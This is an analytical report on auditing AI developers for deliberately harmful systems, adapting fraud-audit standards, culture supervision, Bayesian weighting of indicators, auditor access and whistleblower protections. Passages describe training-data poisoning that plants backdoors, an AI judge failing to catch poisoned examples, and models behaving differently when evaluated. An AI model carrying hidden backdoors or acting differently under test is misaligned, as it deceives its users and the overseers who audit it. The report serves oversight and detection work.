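Auditors of company accounts in many countries follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) sorts the risk factors for fraud into pressures, opportunities and rationalizations, known as the fraud triangle. The triangle goes back to the criminologist Donald Cressey, a student of Sutherland's, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers. Its three parts roughly match strain, missing guardians and neutralization.

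The standard lists conditions that may lead to fraud, such as rapid growth, separately from possible traces of fraud, such as altered documents, missing electronic records, or managers who keep the auditor away from certain employees. Traces usually deserve more weight, because the conditions can persist for years at an honest company.

The IAASB also warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by ordinary employees, since managers can often manipulate records or override controls. It suggests surprise visits, interviews with staff outside the finance department and evidence from outside the company. The order of its examples of warning signs does not reflect how important or common they are, so an auditor cannot get a score by counting them.

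De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has supervised behavior and culture at financial institutions since 2011. DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* compares an organization to an iceberg. Supervisors can observe how a board leads, decides and communicates, which is the visible part. They then try to find out how its members treat one another and what they believe about their work, which is the part below the surface.

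Supervisors ask whether a board has ever given up an opportunity or changed a target because it conflicted with the company's values. They also ask who had a vote in a decision and whether the board brought in risk staff early enough. At Volkswagen, an honest answer to the first question might have been that nobody had seriously considered changing the sales target.

DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews examinations of 19 banks since 2015. The supervisors studied groups, usually boards, rather than individuals. At about half of the banks, control staff were not involved enough in decisions. About half also had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and these banks left even less room for criticism. At one bank, employees concluded that commercial success mattered more than avoiding risk, because top managers gave attention to commercial successes but not to business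 that staff had turned down as too risky.

DNB chose most of these banks because it already had concerns about them, and it did not test whether its findings predict lawbreaking. The method also requires time and access. According to Global Relay's commentary *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture*, it is almost impossible to judge informal influences on behavior from policies and other documents alone.

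Anonymous employee reviews can be a cheaper source of information. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) used Glassdoor reviews to predict corporate violations. Their data covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of more than 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. They identified words whose frequency differed between reviews of companies that later broke the law and reviews of similar companies that did not. They combined these words into a risk index and tested it on data they had not used to build it.

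The index improved predictions that already accounted for company size, performance, industry risk, press coverage and past violations. It was most useful for predicting longer-term risk, particularly at companies with little history of misconduct, where auditors have the least information. The words linked to violations included "favoritism" and "hostile" but also "compliance" and "strict", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Good Jobs First. A single word is therefore weak evidence, since employees might mention compliance whether their company enforces the rules or ignores them.

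In another study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, employees' ratings of their company fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years of financial misconduct. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of this size would move an average company only to about the 42nd percentile. The drop was concentrated among older employees, employees in the headquarters' state and likely managers, all of whom may have known more about the misconduct. An auditor could look at these groups separately, because a company-wide average may hide a drop in their ratings.

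Both studies rely on detected violations. They also suit large companies with many reviews better than a young AI developer. An inner circle of four people, like the one at FTX, would hardly change an average rating.

### Pressure

The tables below cover six groups of indicators. "Moderate" means an experiment or a comparison of offenders with others supports the indicator. "Weak" means the support comes from known cases, expert advice or conflicting studies. "By analogy" marks indicators that nobody has documented in a deliberately harmful AI system.

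| What to look at | Evidence | Strength | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates or test scores that the company's own specialists call unreachable | The goal-setting experiment; Volkswagen | Moderate, by analogy | Many teams miss ambitious goals and admit it |
| Results that barely pass after repeated failures | The same experiment; FTX's backdated revenue | Moderate, by analogy | Staff fixed the problem and stopped once the model passed |
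| Losses, an urgent need for money, or very high expectations | Studies of many firms disagree | Weak, by analogy | Most fast-growing companies have them |

Public accounts mostly concern the last row. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have grown very fast and committed to heavy spending on computing.

The IAASB's list of pressures includes rapid growth and a need to finance major research, and both companies seem to have these. It also includes operating losses, but only those that make bankruptcy, foreclosure or a hostile takeover imminent. Fast growth and heavy spending do not show that either company is in such danger.

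Fast growth and a need for money don't distinguish an honest developer from a dishonest one if nearly every leading developer has both. They also don't show how financial pressure reaches the people who train and test models. A company losing billions might still let its safety team delay a release, while a profitable one might threaten to dismiss evaluators who hold up a launch. An auditor would learn more from internal targets and from how the developer responded the last time a model failed a test.

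### Structure

| What to look at | Evidence | Strength | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who can exempt a project from review and also controls the reviewers | FTX; IAASB lists domination by one person or a small group | Weak, by analogy | Emergencies; founders often run young companies |
| Live products or shared training machines that accept unreviewed changes | Grok's prompt in February 2025; ByteDance | Weak | Researchers need to work quickly |
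| A secret project that no independent person has seen as a whole | Crypto AG; Biopreparat | Weak, by analogy | Trade secrets; lawful classified work |
| Safety staff who leave, or who cannot find out who should act on a warning | Grok's image editing, mostly from unnamed former employees | Weak | Competitors hired them; the company was reorganizing |

Under the accounting standard, a dominant manager is less of a concern if they also own the business, partly because an owner's close involvement can make up for other missing controls. That reasoning is much less reassuring for AI, because an owner who has little to gain by stealing from their own company could still gain a great deal from a model secretly loyal to them.

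An auditor can test the first indicator by asking for a list of every exemption from review in the past year and tracing a few from start to finish. For each one, they can ask who requested it, who approved it, and whether the approver could safely have refused. They also need to check the list against the system's logs, because a manager who wanted to hide an exemption would leave it out.

### Culture

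| What to look at | Evidence | Strength | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety warnings without a recorded answer | Volkswagen; reportedly X | Weak | Someone answered in conversation; the warning was mistaken |
| Exceptions to safety rules that keep recurring | The *Challenger* disaster; FTX | Weak, by analogy | The rule is out of date |
| A code of conduct that managers do not enforce | Combined research on individual decisions | Moderate, by analogy | The code is new; nobody has broken it |
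| Employee reviews that increasingly describe hostility or favoritism | Campbell and Shang | Moderate, by analogy | Recent layoffs; a few angry reviewers |

In *Detoxing Corporate Culture*, van Rooij, Fine and van der Graaf list seven signs of a toxic culture: strain, obstructed communication, normalization of deviance, opportunity, neutralization, blaming rogue employees, and a gap between what leaders proclaim and what staff experience. They are turning the list into a risk assessment tool. The list is based on the same three scandals as van Rooij and Fine's earlier study.

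Two of these signs, neutralization and the blaming of rogue employees, are easiest to see after a scandal, which is too late for an auditor. But every developer has small incidents, and auditors can look for the same signs in the internal reports on them. If each report attributes the incident to one person's mistake and never mentions a deadline or a missing control, the company may be avoiding larger causes, though it may also have had several careless employees.

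To find unanswered warnings, an auditor should randomly select warnings from engineers' and testers' messages and check whether each one led to a decision. Asking managers for examples would mostly produce warnings they had handled well.

### Individuals

| What to look at | Evidence | Strength | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unresolved grievance held by someone who can alter a model alone | ByteDance; Davis Lu; research on the "critical path" | Weak | Most aggrieved employees never harm anyone |
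| Repeated security violations, or access that a person's job no longer requires | Lu; past cases of sabotage | Weak, by analogy | Impractical rules; urgent work; nobody updated the permissions |

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report security violations to regulators, whether or not anyone meant harm, along with the number of people flagged as possible insider risks. They would also count the people who can use versions of a model with reduced safeguards and those who can access the weights of older but still powerful models. These numbers show how many people could do harm, and an auditor can collect them without judging anyone's character.

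The IAASB lists signs of dissatisfaction with the company among its risk factors for theft, but an engineer who keeps objecting to an unsafe release will also look dissatisfied. An auditor who gives management a list of unhappy employees might identify future whistleblowers. It is safer to start from an unexplained change to a system and ask who made it than to start by judging employees' character.

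### State influence

| What to look at | Evidence | Strength | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders, contracts or test lists that include a harmful function | Uyghur detection in China | Strong if the document names the function | An official copied an old specification; the company never supplied the function |
| Good security fixes that managers reject for some customers, especially in favor of an outsider's version | Crypto AG | Weak, by analogy | The fix slowed the product or broke something else |
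| Looser rules on permitted uses soon after meetings with officials | Reasoning from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Very weak, by analogy | New customers or new laws required different terms |

A tender is stronger evidence than anything else in these tables because the buyer can state the harmful purpose in it. But it doesn't show that the supplier built the harmful function, so the auditor also needs test results or the product itself.

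Secrecy laws may prevent an auditor from examining the other two indicators. The audit report should then list the unanswered questions. Otherwise readers might take the lack of findings as reassurance.

### The system itself

| What to look at | Evidence | Strength | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different behavior or settings for evaluators and ordinary customers | Volkswagen | Weak, by analogy | The model learned to recognize tests; the company was releasing an update in stages |
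| Gaps in the records that connect training data, saved versions of the model and the finished product | IAASB lists missing evidence of how staff developed and tested program changes | Weak, by analogy | Hurried research; careless record-keeping |
| Better treatment of one person or organization than of comparable ones | Grok's prompt in February 2025 | Weak | The training data contains more about that person |

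Records matter so much because reading the training data is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes. If 250 of a billion training documents were malicious and an auditor checked a random million, the sample would contain at least one malicious document only about 22% of the time, and the auditor would still have to recognize it.

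Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking where each batch of data came from, who added it and who approved it. Digitally signing the model at each stage of training would show whether someone later replaced a version.

### How much an indicator should change an auditor's mind

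An example with invented numbers shows how to combine this evidence. Of 10,000 companies, 2% have built a deliberately harmful system. A set of indicators is present at 70% of these guilty companies and 20% of the innocent ones. Separately, an insider reports wrongdoing at 40% of the guilty companies and, mistakenly or maliciously, 2% of the innocent ones.

| | Guilty companies | Innocent companies | Share that are guilty |
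|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| With the indicators | 140 | 1,960 | 7% |
| With the indicators and an independent insider report | 56 | 39 | 59% |

The second row follows from Bayes' rule:

P(guilty | indicators) = (0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.07

The indicators more than triple the probability of guilt, but 14 out of 15 companies that have them are innocent. They justify a closer look but are far too weak to support an accusation. The insider report is much stronger evidence because it is 20 times as common at guilty companies as at innocent ones, whereas the indicators are only 3.5 times as common. Even so, about four in ten companies with both the indicators and an insider report are innocent.

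If the auditor finds the indicators but no insider has reported anything, the probability that the company is guilty falls only from about 7% to 4%. Most guilty companies in the example have no insider report either, so the lack of one is weak evidence of innocence.

The 59% figure assumes that among innocent companies, those with the indicators are no more likely to have a report than those without, and that the same is true among guilty companies. But employees at a harsh and secretive company may be quicker to suspect wrongdoing even when there is none. If 5% of the innocent companies with the indicators had a report, instead of 2%, then 98 innocent companies would have both the indicators and a report, instead of 39, and the probability of guilt would fall to 56 in 154, or 36%.

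Fear can also silence people at guilty companies. If reports come from only 30% of the guilty companies with the indicators, the probability of guilt falls further, to 30%. If an insider has seen only the indicators and inferred the rest, the report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 7%.

An auditor should ask insiders what they saw firsthand. If an insider reports that a manager had a named file removed from the safety tests on a certain date, the auditor has new information that they can check. An insider who says "Management is ruthless, so they must be hiding something" is mostly repeating the culture indicators.

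Nobody knows the true base rate for AI developers, and the answer depends heavily on it. With everything else as in the original example, the results would be:

| Base rate | With the indicators | With an independent report as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 26% |
| 2% | 7% | 59% |
| 10% | 28% | 89% |

Any precise probability an auditor gave for a real company would be a guess, so the calculation is more useful for deciding which evidence to seek next. One record that an innocent company would be very unlikely to have is stronger evidence than five more indicators that most innocent companies share.

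### What access auditors have

Anyone can read tenders, employee reviews and published accounts, or test a product as an ordinary user. To check most of the other indicators, auditors need to see internal targets, logs and training records, and to speak privately with staff.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors secure access to most of this, including staff interviews and records of how a company makes decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, which is the assurance that matters most when looking for deliberate harm. In January 2026 they judged that the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible.

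The proposal covers risks from misuse, unintended behavior, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction. A developer that deliberately makes its own product harmful does not clearly belong to any of these categories, although sabotage by an employee could count as a security failure. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to verify companies' claims and examine the whole organization. Both would help expose deliberate harm, but auditors would be more likely to find it if looking for it were explicitly part of their job.

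Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions.

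When Anthropic first promised such access in September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of a veto answers part of this criticism, but Anthropic offered the access voluntarily, and METR, unlike a regulator, cannot demand it.

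Evaluators can also miss a project outside the scope they agreed with a company. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, and evaluators could add a list of what they did not examine.

Redactions can also give readers a different impression than the one the evaluators formed. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version, which METR read, put the central estimate just under two but called a higher figure plausible. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

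Accountants treat denied access and long delays as possible signs of fraud. AI developers have stronger reasons than most companies to restrict access, because leaked model weights or security details could do serious damage. An auditor can test such a reason by offering to examine the material on the company's own premises. If the company still refuses, its reason becomes less convincing.

### Protection for people who report

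Mandatory self-reporting by companies may miss serious events. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Yet a legal analysis cited by Slabe concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Regulators may therefore depend on employees to report incidents that companies do not.

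SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If the report accuses an executive or director, the company does not have to share it with the accused.

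The protection has three limits. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a backdoor by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. "Catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so sexualized images like those Grok made would probably not qualify. The law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Embedded evaluators are not on that list, so an employee who confided in METR could not count on this protection.

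EU law covers more people. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, trainees and former employees as well as current staff. They can report directly to an authority, and in some circumstances to the public, for example if the authority fails to act in time. If the company then dismisses them, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive also lets a company appoint an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could give that role to an independent evaluator.

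The EU directive and SB 53 offer little protection to someone inside a classified project. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and SB 53 does not override federal secrecy law. An employee who discovered a state-directed backdoor might therefore commit a crime by describing it to an auditor who lacks the required clearance.
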